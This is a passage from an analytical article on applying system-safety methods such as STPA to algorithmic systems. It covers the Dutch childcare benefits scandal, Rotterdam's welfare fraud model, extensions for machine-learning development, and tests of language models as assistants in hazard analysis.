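The VA's alerts were meant to protect the patients they concerned, whereas Dutch officials used software to decide which benefit claims to check for mistakes or fraud, and claimants were harmed. In the childcare benefits scandal, the tax administration wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and drove many of them into poverty or deeper into it, according to *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* (Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2026). The paper attributes the accusations to an algorithm, but official inquiries describe a wider system of caseworkers, debt collectors, a database of suspicions and very strict rules.

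### The risk model and the caseworkers

From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch benefits office, then part of the tax administration, used a risk model each month to choose which new or changed applications for childcare and rent benefit its staff should check. The office helps parents pay for childcare and later recovers any overpayment. The junior minister responsible explained the model in a letter to parliament (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021). Analysts and enforcement staff chose the indicators, such as how many people and how many children were registered at an address. The model adjusted the indicators' weights as staff added new examples of correct and incorrect applications. It then ranked applications by the estimated chance of a mistake, and caseworkers checked as many of the highest-ranked ones as they had time for.

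A caseworker, not the model, decided who was entitled to benefit, after asking for evidence of the parents' working hours, their own contribution to the fees and the childcare provider's registration. Until October 2019, the office applied the rules so strictly that a caseworker could reject the whole claim and demand all the money back if some information was missing or the parents had not paid a small part of their contribution. For example, a hypothetical family that received €12,000 and left €300 of its own share unpaid could owe the full €12,000.

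An official study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), examined how caseworkers treated people after the model selected them. The model selected almost 93,000 applications from more than 80,000 people, and caseworkers reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of cases. About 5,500 of these people are also recognised victims of the scandal. Most of the affected families must therefore have come under suspicion in other ways. One was a series of investigations into childcare agencies, conducted without the model, after which the office could check the parents who used those agencies.

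The high share of corrections does not show that the model was good at finding people who were not entitled to benefit, because some applications were probably labelled "incorrect" only because the applicant had not fully answered a letter. In the study's sample of childcare claims that the model had selected, caseworkers wrote to 448 applicants for information, and 221 did not reply fully. Caseworkers sent reminders to only 71 of those 221 and went straight to reducing or stopping the benefit for the rest. The researchers chose the sample to cover different outcomes, so these proportions may not hold for all applicants.

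The study found no sign that caseworkers treated people selected by the model more harshly than people selected in other ways. This offers limited reassurance, because the office had also labelled the comparison groups high-risk, and the group for rent benefit was unsuitable for comparison. The model could still harm people by determining who faced a strict check. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. A later analysis found that the people selected were often single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality.

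### The database of suspicions

The tax administration also kept a database called FSV, in which staff recorded tip-offs and other signals of possible fraud. PwC's *Onderzoek effecten FSV Toeslagen* (2021), commissioned by the tax administration, examined 450 files to estimate what happened to the 9,084 people whom the benefits office entered in FSV between 2014 and 2019. Staff made up to four decisions about each person.

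| Decision | What PwC found |
|---|---|
| Is the signal worth investigating? | An earlier entry in the database could lead to a new one |
| Is the person entitled to the benefit? | Staff stopped about 500 people's benefits without establishing that they were not entitled |
| Did the person act with intent or gross negligence? | In about 300 cases where staff decided "yes", no report explained why |
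| Is the person to blame for the debt? | In about 1,000 cases where staff decided "yes", no report explained why |

Staff concluded that about 5,800 of the 9,084 people had received benefit they were not entitled to, and that about 1,200 had received the right amount. The outcome for the rest is unknown. The 5,800 had not necessarily committed fraud, since a parent who reported a rise in income late would also fall into this group.

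Caseworkers also lacked complete information about the people they judged. PwC had to combine about ten computer systems to reconstruct each file. A few specialist reviewers were supposed to check the most serious decisions, and their surviving reports often softened the original judgement. But about 4,000 of the 5,800 findings against people had no report, so in Reason's terms, a useful layer of defence was usually missing.

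### Signals recorded by different standards

*Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* (Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, 2025) applies STPA to the scandal, taking several of its facts from PwC's study. It identifies three mechanisms that made harm more likely. The first is a lack of coordination between controllers, the problem Leveson illustrated with the steel plant's broken signal.

Several divisions of the tax administration wrote to the same database under different rules. The benefits office recorded a signal only after its fraud desk had judged it worth investigating. The divisions for private individuals and small businesses recorded signals first and assessed them later. If they found nothing to investigate, they marked the entry "closed", but other staff could still read it. An entry could therefore mean that someone had already seen grounds for an investigation, or only that a signal had arrived.

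The categories did not suit the benefits office's work either. The office used the "information requests" category for almost anything that was not a fraud signal, including questions from parents and reports from victims of identity theft. The field for recording whether the person was a perpetrator or a victim was optional. PwC estimates that about 200 people came under extra scrutiny for more than 30 days because of an information request.

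Staff could not easily correct these misunderstandings. The database did not log who had viewed or changed an entry, so caseworkers could not trace the history of an entry they doubted. In the early years about 4,500 employees could read the database, and staff deleted the signals of only 21 of the 9,084 people. A wrong or outdated entry could therefore mislead many employees for years.

### The list that supplied training data

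Enbergs and colleagues call their second mechanism a runaway feedback loop, a process that amplifies its own effects. It began with the monitoring list, to which a member of the fraud team added people by hand. Every application or change that a listed person submitted then went to a caseworker. PwC counted 4,343 people on the list, who stayed there for an average of 4.8 years. About 400 remained after staff had concluded that they had received the right benefit.

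The Staatssecretaris van Financiën confirmed that the office used the results of these checks to train the risk model. Results from listed people entered the training data throughout the model's use. This is consistent with PwC's finding of no sign that the database supplied data to the model, because the list and the database were separate. The database had no automatic connection to the model, although the office had used cases from an earlier version of the database to train the model in 2013.

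The loop had two branches, one that kept a person under suspicion and one that spread suspicion to similar people:

```text
Person:  on the list -> every application checked -> mistake found
         -> debt -> new fraud signal -> on the list

Model:   on the list -> every application checked -> mistake found
         -> training example -> similar people score higher
         -> more of them checked -> more training examples
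```

The first branch was not automatic. When someone asked for help repaying a debt, the fraud team assessed whether that person was to blame for it, and sometimes entered them in the database as a result. About half the people in the database were also on the monitoring list. *Indicatoren gebruikt bij het risicoclassificatiemodel voor kinderopvangtoeslag door de jaren heen*, an official table of the model's indicators, includes the number of outstanding repayment claims against an applicant. A past check that produced a debt could therefore also raise the person's later risk score.

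A hypothetical example shows how uneven checks could make the list appear justified. Suppose 1,000 listed families and 1,000 others each submit one application a year for five years. Both groups make mistakes in 10% of their applications. Caseworkers check every application from a listed family but only 4% of the rest, and they find every mistake in the applications they check.

| Over five years | Listed families | Other families |
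|---|---|---|
| Applications | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Applications with a mistake | 500 | 500 |
| Applications checked | 5,000 | 200 |
| Mistakes found | 500 | 20 |

A manager who counts only the mistakes found will see 25 times as many among listed families and may conclude that the list works. Dividing by the number of checks removes the difference, because staff found mistakes in 10% of checked applications in both groups. But this works only if the checks are equally thorough. If caseworkers demand full evidence from listed families and only glance at other applications, they may find just 10 of the 20 mistakes among unlisted families. The rates are then 10% and 5%, so listed families still look twice as likely to make mistakes.

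The pattern can also spread to people who were never on the list. Suppose single parents head 60% of the listed families and 20% of the others, and the analysts count every unchecked application as correct. With equally thorough checks, the records show mistakes in 304 of 4,000 applications from single parents (7.6%) and 216 of 6,000 from everyone else (3.6%). A model trained on these records will rate single parents as about twice as risky and send more of them to caseworkers, although 10% of applications in both groups actually contain mistakes.

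The Dutch office may not have counted unchecked applications as correct, and the minister does not explain in the letter how staff chose the correct examples, so the strength of the real loop is uncertain. If each listed person submitted one application or change a year, the list would have led to about 21,000 checks, compared with the 93,000 applications the model selected. That would be enough to influence the training data, but the figure is only a rough guess. The office's limited staff also kept the number of checks from growing indefinitely. The loop more likely concentrated checks on certain kinds of people, so "runaway" is a slightly misleading name.

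The office in the example could weaken the loop in two ways. It could remove people from the list after a fixed period unless someone gave a new reason to keep them there. It could also check a random sample of all applications equally thoroughly and use the results to test whether listed people made more mistakes.

### The "1x1" box

The third mechanism is a mismatch between what people believed and what was true, or in Leveson's terms a wrong process model. Staff who entered someone in the database could tick a box labelled "1x1". According to PwC, a tick meant that a special collection team should handle any debt outside the automatic process. Enbergs and colleagues describe it as a sign that the case needed further assessment. Debt collectors read it as proof of fraud, which it was not in either account.

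The misunderstanding mattered because a family that the office considered to blame for its debt could lose access to a repayment plan based on its income, however little it could afford. The standard plan divided a debt into 24 monthly payments, so the invented family with a debt of €12,000 would owe €500 a month. A family that could not afford this could ask for a personal plan. If it could pay €100 a month, it would pay €2,400 over two years. The office would then stop actively pursuing the rest, though for three years it could still deduct money from later benefits.

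The collectors were supposed to ask the fraud team whether the person was to blame. When they were busy, they sometimes looked in the database themselves and relied on the box. A tick there recorded a suspicion, but it seemed to mean that the suspicion had been confirmed. Operators at Three Mile Island had misread their valve signal in much the same way.

Staff had ticked the box for 4,108 people, and the office refused a personal plan or a debt settlement to about 1,000 of them. PwC thinks the box was the reason in some of these cases but could not establish how many. Enbergs and colleagues write that staff ticked the box by default before assessing people who had unknowingly submitted a faulty return. If this was the rule, staff followed it inconsistently, because they ticked the box for fewer than half of the 9,084 people.

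A clearer label or a record of whether anyone had completed the assessment would have prevented some harm. But the database already had a separate "fraud" box, and staff sometimes ticked it even after finding that the person had received the right benefit. Better labels would help only if all divisions used them the same way and corrected them when an investigation ended.

### Rotterdam's fraud model

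Dutch authorities other than the national benefits office also used software in this way. By the end of 2024, the national register of public algorithms listed 80 for social welfare, 28 of them for detecting fraud, according to Buszydlik and colleagues. They used a form of STPA to study a model that Rotterdam had used to select people on long-term social assistance for re-examination. The journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports had obtained the model's code and training data.

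The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, missed appointments and relationships. In 2019 it prompted 22% of the city's fraud investigations. Lighthouse Reports found that it performed poorly and selected people from vulnerable groups, such as single mothers, more often than expected. Its training data probably contributed to this, because staff had chosen whom to investigate in the past and may have concentrated on certain groups. The city stopped using the model in 2021.

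Buszydlik and colleagues identified five types of hazard and considered whether explanations of the model's output could reduce each one. They assumed the explanations would be as accurate and useful as possible.

| Hazard | How it could arise | Could explanations reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Poor data | The model learns from biased or irrelevant information | Not enough; people must decide which information is appropriate |
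| Misinterpreted output | Staff cannot tell when to overrule the model | Yes, in part |
| Lack of transparency | Recipients do not know that a model selected them | No; the city has to tell them |
| Unreliable complaints | Recipients fear losing support or cannot challenge a complex score, so complaints come late | Yes, in part |
| Poor feedback to the model | It keeps selecting people whom investigators have already cleared | No; the city has to change the selection process |

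So explanations could reduce two of the five, but only to a limited extent. Staff could study how pairs of characteristics affect the score, but 315 characteristics form 49,455 pairs. Another method shows a person what would have to change for the model to give a different result. Buszydlik and colleagues examined this method for the Rotterdam model and found that some explanations required changes to as many as 70 characteristics.

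For complaints, Buszydlik and colleagues suggest explanations that recommend something the person can do, such as attending appointments. This advice may be useful, but it could also place the burden of correcting a bad model on the people it selects. The most important characteristic was age, which nobody can change. Buszydlik and colleagues acknowledge that recipients would also need help from another person. *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop* (Schmude, Pahr and colleagues, 2026) takes up this idea with an interface that helps social counsellors understand and challenge a welfare-fraud system.

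The last row of the table resembles the monitoring list. If a person's circumstances stay the same, the model is likely to give them a high score again, even after an investigation has found no fraud. An explanation would accurately describe why the model selected them, but the city would still investigate an innocent person twice. A simple limit on repeat investigations would do more to prevent this than an explanation would.

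These results do not show how much harm the model caused, because Buszydlik and colleagues worked from public documents, assumed some links in their control diagram, and described hazards that could have occurred. As in the analysis of diagnostic software, several entries, such as poor data, are causes of hazards under the handbook's definition, not hazards themselves. Their conclusion about explanations is more persuasive because it depends mainly on where in the process each problem arises. For example, a clear explanation of a risk score cannot inform someone who never learns that the score exists.

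### What public professionals see as the risks

For *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector* (2024), Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues interviewed 12 professionals from ten Dutch public bodies. Half worked for organisations that used machine learning and half for agencies that supervised its use. The interviewees included data scientists, managers, a researcher and an adviser. The interviewers asked broad questions about risks and ways to reduce them, then compared the answers with Leveson's concepts.

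They grouped the risks into five categories: complex organisations, weak safety culture, lack of knowledge, poor data and algorithms, and complex systems. Some answers closely match the childcare case. One interview concerned a citizen who repeatedly suffered from wrong decisions. When all the organisations finally met, they discovered that the one receiving the data understood it differently from the one supplying it. Another interviewee warned that when several people share responsibility, each may assume that "it will probably be all right".

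Delfos and colleagues also noted that the professionals did not mention explicit safety goals and constraints, organisational causes in the design of systems, a control structure for safety, or the tendency of systems to drift towards higher risk in the interviews. Delfos and colleagues recommend that policymakers pay more attention to all four.

TU Delft's *How system safety can make Machine Learning systems safer* (2024), a university article about the study, turns this into practical advice. Designers should decide in advance which accidents they want to prevent, and organisations should keep considering safety in later evaluations and enforce their safety requirements. Delfos also warns against treating bias as a purely technical fault. In an example much like Dobbe's, crime records reflect where police patrol, so an engineer who looks only at the model will miss the cause of the bias.

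The advice is sensible, but the interviews are weak evidence that Leveson's theory is the best way to understand these systems. The researchers built their initial categories from that theory and did not test another theory against the same answers. Many of the risks would fit equally well among Reason's latent conditions. Professionals who did not mention a topic in a broad interview may also still consider it at work. They were not specialists in system safety, and nobody asked them directly about control structures or drift.

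### Did the harm come from law and policy?

A critic could argue that these analyses misidentify the cause, because nobody had lost control and officials were carrying out a harsh policy. The family in the example owed €12,000 because the office demanded the whole benefit back over €300, which it could have done without an algorithm. Politicians also wanted tougher action after news in 2013 that a group had used false addresses to claim benefits on a large scale.

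Much of this objection is well supported. The Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, lists wrong choices in making and carrying out laws first among its specific conclusions and says they laid the basis for much of the misery. PwC blamed the office's inconsistent handling of signals and did not consider the database the root cause. Enbergs and colleagues leave the all-or-nothing recovery of benefits out of their three mechanisms, although it made small mistakes ruinous.

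A supporter of STAMP could reply that law and policy are part of the control structure, since Leveson places legislators at the top. Officials can follow orders perfectly and still violate a safety constraint such as "no family may lose a whole year's benefit over a small mistake". This reply is consistent with the theory, but if every harmful policy counts as inadequate control, calling the scandal a loss of control explains little by itself. The analyst still has to identify who could have changed the policy and why they did not.

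One possible reason is poor feedback. People filed only 3,700 objections and 334 court appeals over the 93,000 applications that the model selected. Officials could have concluded from these numbers that most corrections were fair, but some families may have lacked the money, knowledge or confidence to object. The figures alone cannot show which explanation is right.

If the office had recovered only the €300, the family would have owed €12.50 a month under the standard plan, and the "1x1" box would have mattered much less. The family could still have spent years on the monitoring list, with delays to every new claim. If the office had instead kept the strict rule but fixed the list, the box and the database, fewer families would have faced repeated checks or lost access to affordable repayment plans, but those whom caseworkers did check could still have owed €12,000. The policy determined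 much of the damage from each mistake, and the software and records influenced who suffered it and for how long, so preventing the scandal would have required changes to both.

### Whose losses count?

Changing the policy also depends on recognising what happened to the family as a loss. The benefits office wanted to prevent improper payments and save applicants from large debts later. An analyst who counted only improper payments as losses would have judged a strict check successful whenever it recovered money. If the analyst also listed "a family loses benefit it is entitled to" as a loss, the same check would be a possible hazard. Listing "a family faces repeated investigation without good reason" would make the years on the monitoring list count as a harm even if the family kept all its money.

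Enbergs and colleagues mention harm to citizens, but their short paper does not list the losses behind their analysis. Buszydlik and colleagues more explicitly define the aim as giving assistance to the right people, at the right time and in the right amount. They therefore count as losses both payments to ineligible people and unnecessary interruptions in assistance to eligible people. This definition is a fairer starting point, but it does not clearly cover the stress of an investigation or discrimination against someone whose payments continue.

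The available evidence also over-represents the losses that officials recorded. The official study of the model did not assess effects on people's private lives. Delfos and colleagues interviewed people who run or supervise these systems, but no benefit recipients. PwC relied on the office's own files and conversations with its staff. It estimates that about 500 people sent in evidence and never received a reply, but warns that the true number is higher. Some parents said they had submitted documents that the office had no record of.

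## Extending STPA to data collection and model training

When analysts apply STPA to a learned model, they usually diagram the system in use, but the cause of an error may be a choice somebody made while collecting data or training the model. For example, the Dutch benefits office trained its risk model partly on checks of people it already suspected. A diagram of caseworkers using the model would not show this, because staff chose whom to check before the office trained the model.

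*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) notes that a model may be inaccurate because people labelled its training examples wrongly, because the data were contaminated, or because training stopped too soon. An operator would see the same poor results in all three cases. Each needs a different remedy, though, so the developer can't tell what to fix if the analyst records only that the model is inaccurate.

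### DeepSTPA

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers on STPA and systems with learned components, mostly vehicles, ships and robots. Only two modelled how developers built the system as well as how it operated. All 31 treated the learned model as a single block.

Qi and colleagues proposed DeepSTPA, an extension that keeps STPA's basic steps but enlarges the control structure. It adds control loops for preparing data and for training, evaluating and deploying the model, with the developers as controllers. It also divides the model into layers, the successive stages of calculation in a neural network.

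The example is an automatic emergency brake trained by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns which ones earn the most reward. The developer builds simulated traffic instead of collecting a dataset, and writes a reward function, the rule that scores each action. The analysis lists five unsafe control actions.

| Part of the diagram | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Preparing the simulation | The developer writes an incomplete reward function |
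| Training | The developer chooses the wrong training settings |
| The car on the road | The braking software does not give the correct signal |
| Inside the model | A layer scans its input too coarsely and loses detail |
| Inside the model | The model misjudges the value of the best action |

If the car fails to brake for a cyclist, an STPA of the car on the road would record the wrong signal and might stop there. With DeepSTPA, the analyst can follow the loops back to the developer and ask whether the reward function penalised hitting cyclists or only hitting other cars.

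Qi and colleagues say that the original STPA cannot find the developer's mistakes without these extra loops. That is true if the analyst leaves developers out of the diagram, but Leveson's theory already includes a control hierarchy for development. DeepSTPA therefore mainly applies an existing part of STAMP that most of the surveyed papers had neglected.

Dividing the model into layers is less convincing. The developer, not the layer, chooses how coarsely the layer scans its input. The last two entries would fit better as causes of the wrong braking signal than as control actions. The resulting safety requirements are also mostly general advice on reinforcement learning. One is to add experience replay (training repeatedly on stored past experience), but the paper's description of the training stage already includes a store for this purpose.

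Qi and colleagues rated DeepSTPA as more comprehensive than ordinary STPA but slower, costlier and more difficult. They based these ratings on their own judgement and on one braking example, which they compared with another team's earlier analysis. DeepSTPA is best seen as an early step. Later work also includes development in the analysis. For instance, *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* divides its control structure for public-sector algorithms into development and operations.

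### Testing a model that nobody can read

In STPA, the analyst describes what a controller believes and how it decides. Nobody can simply read either from a neural network, so critics can fairly object that the analyst has to guess. Analysts also have to guess what a nurse or pilot believed, but they can usually interview people in the same job.

One reply is to test the model's behaviour instead. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) trained software to deliver packages in a forest with a simulated drone. They trained it on the whole journey, then tested it separately on parts, such as avoiding obstacles, and varied the conditions to find out when unsafe control actions occurred.

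| Wind (metres per second) | Flights that got past the obstacle |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

The hazard list was useful even in still air. The drone always got past a single tree, but it sometimes came closer than the 25-centimetre minimum. Because the analysis had already defined flying too close to an obstacle as a hazard, the tests revealed a problem that a count of completed flights would have missed.

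The results do not support Senczyszyn and colleagues' conclusion that the drone is safe to use in wind of up to 4.5 metres per second if the obstacles resemble those in training. The drone failed one flight in 20 at that wind speed and broke the separation rule even without wind. The tests were also so small that a drone that failed one flight in ten would have about a 12% chance of completing 20 in a row. The researchers planned further training in wind and a penalty for flying too close, but they do not report whether these changes helped.

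Testing is still a good partial answer to the objection, because an operator can ground the drone in strong wind without knowing why the network fails there. But tests cover only the conditions that somebody thought to include, and Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may miss rare failures. They also say the tests can link failures to conditions but give only limited insight into why the network fails.

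### PHASE and its three cases

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) respond to the same problem by focusing on the people and processes around the model. They found that developers have little control over what a model learns internally but can control its data, its evaluation and how people use it. Under their guideline, Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE), analysts therefore draw boundaries around these activities instead of around the model alone.

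They developed PHASE by applying STPA to three systems and drawing three control diagrams for each. The table gives one unsafe control action from each system.

| System | Who controls whom | Unsafe control action | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis warning for premature babies (linear regression) | The data team selects and processes hospital records | The team selects unsuitable clinical variables | It did not ask doctors which data it needed |
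| Automatic insulin delivery (reinforcement learning) | The software sets the dose for a pump, which delivers insulin to the patient | The software sets too large a dose | The glucose monitor gives a wrong reading |
| Image generator (generative model) | A responsible-AI team sets requirements for the product team, which filters the training data | The responsible-AI team sends its requirements too late | It has too many reviews to finish |

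The sepsis model uses linear regression, which calculates a weighted sum of a patient's readings. Rismani and colleagues warn that some variables may be in the records only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. An order for a blood culture would be one example. A model that used it would look accurate on past records, partly because the order reflects the doctor's suspicion, but the model is meant to warn doctors before they suspect sepsis. If a diagram of the ward shows that warnings came too late, analysts can find the cause in a diagram of data preparation.

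This case also required a flexible control structure, so Rismani and colleagues drew two versions for the ward. They placed the physician above the software if doctors may ignore its alarms, and below it if the hospital requires doctors to respond. The same choice arises with the sepsis alert in the hypothetical hospital described earlier.

In the insulin system, the software receives only the glucose monitor's readings, so the patient has no direct way to correct it. The analysts needed a separate boundary for daily operation, where control passes from people to software. Another diagram placed the developer above the software because the developer writes the reward function. A poor reward function might favour a quick fall in glucose at the expense of the patient's long-term health. The software can also change its behaviour as it learns from a patient, so the analyst has to revisit the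 diagram after the system is in use.

The image generator required a broader definition of loss. After talking to artists and developers, Rismani and colleagues listed losses of creativity, diversity and reputation, among others. Because people can use an image generator for almost anything, they also had to narrow the scope of the analysis, and chose a filmmaker making a storyboard for a client. In their analysis of training data, the product team might rely on old filters if requirements arrived late. Those filters could let harmful images through or remove too much material from non-English speakers.

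Rismani and colleagues conclude that STPA's main concepts and steps carry over to AI with few adaptations. Identifying unsafe control actions needed the least change, although an action's safety often depended more on its social setting than on its exact timing. They changed the first step most, because they had to consider a broader range of losses and choose new boundaries. In the last step they added loss scenarios in which a model's capabilities or uses change faster than its safeguards. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes a similar hazard in its STPA of advanced AI, namely safeguards that do not match what the deployed model can do.

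The conclusion seems right, and even some of the adaptations are less new than they appear. Leveson had already warned about systems in which one part changes and the rest does not. PHASE mainly adds a set of prompts for people who build AI but have no training in safety engineering.

Using several boundaries makes it harder to trace how an error leads to harm. PHASE can list "the training dataset is mislabelled" as a hazard because it treats data preparation as a system of its own. But a wrong label harms a baby only if training, evaluation and the doctor's decision all fail to correct its effect, and these appear in different diagrams. Rismani and colleagues reply that shared commands and feedback connect the diagrams. An analyst still has to follow those connections to avoid ending up with three separate lists of hazards.

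The three cases are stronger evidence that STPA can be used for AI than that it works better than other methods. One researcher led all three analyses, with advice from co-authors and outside experts. Rismani and colleagues report a comparison with another method only for image generators, where they compared STPA with Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, which lists the ways each part or step could fail. They judged STPA more structured and found that it took account of hazards arising from how a company organises its development work. The sepsis and insulin systems were still in research, so there was no record of harm in use to check the hazards against.

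### Language models as assistants

Both extensions add work, and some researchers hope that language models can do part of it. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used GPT-4o to help analyse a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 stakeholder groups, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. The model then helped merge the hazards into 50, with people deciding how finely to divide them. Analysing the losses took a few minutes and cost less than $2.

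Some of the results were useful. The researchers say they would not otherwise have thought of the chatbot recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in dangerous conditions. They had also planned a dashboard for monitoring the chatbot, and they realised from the analysis that nothing in their plan ensured anyone would look at it. Uber had made a similar mistake with its cameras in Tempe.

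But many entries were minor or far-fetched, and somebody has to sort them. At one minute each, reading 1,159 hazards would take more than 19 hours. Hong and colleagues warn that the lists can become unmanageable and that developers may rely too much on the model or do a superficial analysis. They argue for an approach and illustrate it, but do not test how accurate or complete the lists were.

Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, tested the accuracy of GPT-4o's STPA output. They gave the model the diagram of an aircraft's wheel brakes from Leveson and Thomas's handbook. People familiar with STPA rated 39 of 50 unsafe control actions (78%) and 49 of 50 loss scenarios (98%) as correct and useful. Earlier studies of older models had found that about half the output or less was correct.

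The 98% is misleading because 22 of the 50 loss scenarios concerned hazards from unrelated systems, which the researchers had also given the model. One described a satellite that could not collect scientific data. The judges accepted all 22, although none was relevant to the aircraft brakes being analysed. Excluding them leaves only 27 accepted scenarios out of the 50. The handbook is also public, so GPT-4o may have seen the example during training.

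Accuracy also doesn't measure what a list omits. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent omissions with a tool that creates four slots for every control action, one for each way the action can be unsafe. The language model must fill each slot or explain why that slot does not apply. The researchers tested five models on an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone landing system. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, while Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. When they reran four of the models, the counts varied by 12% or less in 11 of 12 cases.

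The tool can't guarantee a complete analysis, because the language model also draws the control structure. If the model leaves out the team that labels the data, the tool creates no slots for that team's decisions. A longer list may contain more errors or repetition, so the counts alone don't show which model did best.

Specific instructions can make such tools more reliable. Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes, such as inventing a safety standard. Without special instructions, the tool gave fully safe responses to 10% of them. With 21 specific rules for the analysis, that rose to 80%. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference.

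Newer models would probably make fewer errors than GPT-4o did, but it will remain hard to measure what they miss, because nobody has a complete list of hazards to compare with theirs. Even the handbook is an imperfect standard. In another test, GPT-4o linked a bystander's unnecessary exposure to radiation to the loss "physical injury to a patient or nonpatient", a connection the handbook had left out.

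### Cost, probability and repeatability

The number of entries is a problem for human analysts too. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a small system with 20 control actions could have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. The number of scenarios grows in proportion to the number of control actions, at up to 16 for each, although they call the growth exponential. Learned models make the problem worse because data collection and training add many control actions to the diagram.

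The work can still be manageable. For the image generator, the lead researcher spent 10 to 12 hours on each of the three diagrams and the analysis that followed, or about a working week in total, not counting the interviews and workshops. That is a modest amount of time for a product with many users. But it was partly so short because the analysis left things out. For example, it covered only four of the six control actions in the data-preparation diagram. PHASE advises beginners to start with four or five and add detail later, which is sensible only if someone returns to the analysis.

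STPA deliberately leaves out probabilities, which makes it harder for a developer to decide which problems on a long list to fix first. Developers can add measurements afterwards. In the simulator, the drone failed 45% of its flights past the obstacle in wind of 9 metres per second. If a tenth of real flights met such wind and obstacles, this problem alone would cause about 4.5% of flights to fail. That estimate would help an operator decide whether to retrain the drone or ground it in wind, although a simulator may not predict real failures well.

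Qi and colleagues found several papers that combined STPA with other methods, including fault trees and a technique for estimating how likely people are to make errors. These combinations lose some of STPA's simplicity, and their estimates can be only as reliable as the data used to make them. There may be little relevant data for a new use of a learned model.

Two analysts may also produce different lists. Rismani and colleagues accept that an analyst's values affect the result, and that the method is flexible enough for an analyst to leave out social causes as easily as include them. They recommend that several analysts with different backgrounds compare their lists, but they did not measure how closely two analysts would agree. Involving more people is also difficult. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, the full method was too complex for the participants who represented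 the public interest, so they only helped map the system and the researchers completed the analysis.

Disagreement can help a team find hazards, because the combined list will include dangers that one person missed. It is more worrying when a developer uses an STPA to convince a regulator that a product is safe. The developer could draw the boundary to exclude the training data, deal with every hazard inside it, and truthfully report that the analysis was complete. The regulator would therefore need to examine the boundary as well as the list of hazards.

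## Do the two models really differ?

Researchers have extended STPA to cover data collection and training, but an analyst could also add those stages to a Swiss cheese diagram, for example as extra slices for checks on labels and training data. Leveson's criticisms of Reason's model imply that this would not help much. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, mainly attacks the ideas of another safety researcher, Erik Hollnagel, but also sets out a case against the Swiss cheese model. It has five steps:

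1. The Swiss cheese model is a chain of events, and differs from Heinrich's dominoes only in how Reason drew it.
2. The events in the chain are failures, mostly errors by people.
3. Analysts who use such chains assume that the defences fail independently.
4. In real accidents, the defences often fail together, or, especially where software is involved, no part fails at all.
5. The Swiss cheese model therefore misleads the people who use it.

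Andrew Hopkins of the Australian National University rejects almost all of this in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (2023), an essay he wrote for a volume honouring Reason. He sees nothing wrong with Leveson's own approach, but calls it "very similar to Reason's". If he is right, an investigator's choice between the two models is mainly a choice of vocabulary.

### Dominoes and but-for causes

Leveson's example of a chain is a tank explosion. Moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts under pressure, and fragments injure someone. An engineer can remove an event, for instance by keeping the tank dry, or put a barrier between two events, such as a screen that catches the fragments. Leveson argues that slices of cheese are just another way to draw such barriers, and that each event in the chain is necessary and sufficient for the next.

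Hopkins's main reply is that each hole in Reason's model is necessary for the accident but not sufficient. A cause is necessary if the outcome would not have happened without it, which Hopkins calls a "but-for" cause, and sufficient if the outcome must follow from it. In a row of dominoes, the fall of the first is sufficient for the fall of the last. In Reason's model, a hole in one slice normally does no harm because the next slice stops the hazard. Every accident has countless but-for causes, including the fact that the injured worker came to work that day, so Hopkins recommends looking for those that somebody could have controlled.

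Hopkins is right that the Swiss cheese model does not describe a chain in which each event is enough to cause the next. Leveson's example of a bursting tank does not either, because weakened metal bursts only if the pressure is too high for it. But she also uses "linear" in a weaker sense, for causes that run in one direction without feedback. Reason's 2000 drawing is linear in that sense, so distinguishing necessary from sufficient causes does not answer her criticism. The lack of feedback matters for learned software because its past decisions can become training data, as they did in the Dutch benefits office.

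The word "linear" settles little by itself, though. Hollnagel applies it to STAMP too, which Leveson calls "completely wrong".

Hopkins's account has its own difficulty with software that gives advice. He says that if any one barrier had worked, the accident would not have happened. This is true of a nuclear plant's containment building, which can hold in radiation whatever the operators do, but a sepsis alert or a mammogram prompt protects a patient only if someone acts on it. An analyst who draws the software and the clinician as two separate slices may therefore count the software as a backup when it partly depends on the clinician.

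### The emphasis on human error

Leveson also objects that the Swiss cheese model focuses on operators' mistakes and seems to leave out design errors. She writes that if the wings fell off an aircraft, an analyst using the model would hold the pilot largely responsible.

This is a poor description of Reason's theory, which covers engineered defences and, in its later versions, disasters without any operator error. Hopkins gives as examples the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, which resulted from management decisions before launch and not from anything the crews did. Larouzee and Le Coze point out that Leveson, in an earlier paper, mistook the operator's unsafe act for the last event in the drawing, when the last event is the accident.

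The objection applies better to some methods that others built on the model. If the software performed as its vendor promised and the nurse followed every rule, an analyst using HFACS may have no unsafe act to start from.

### Do the defences fail independently?

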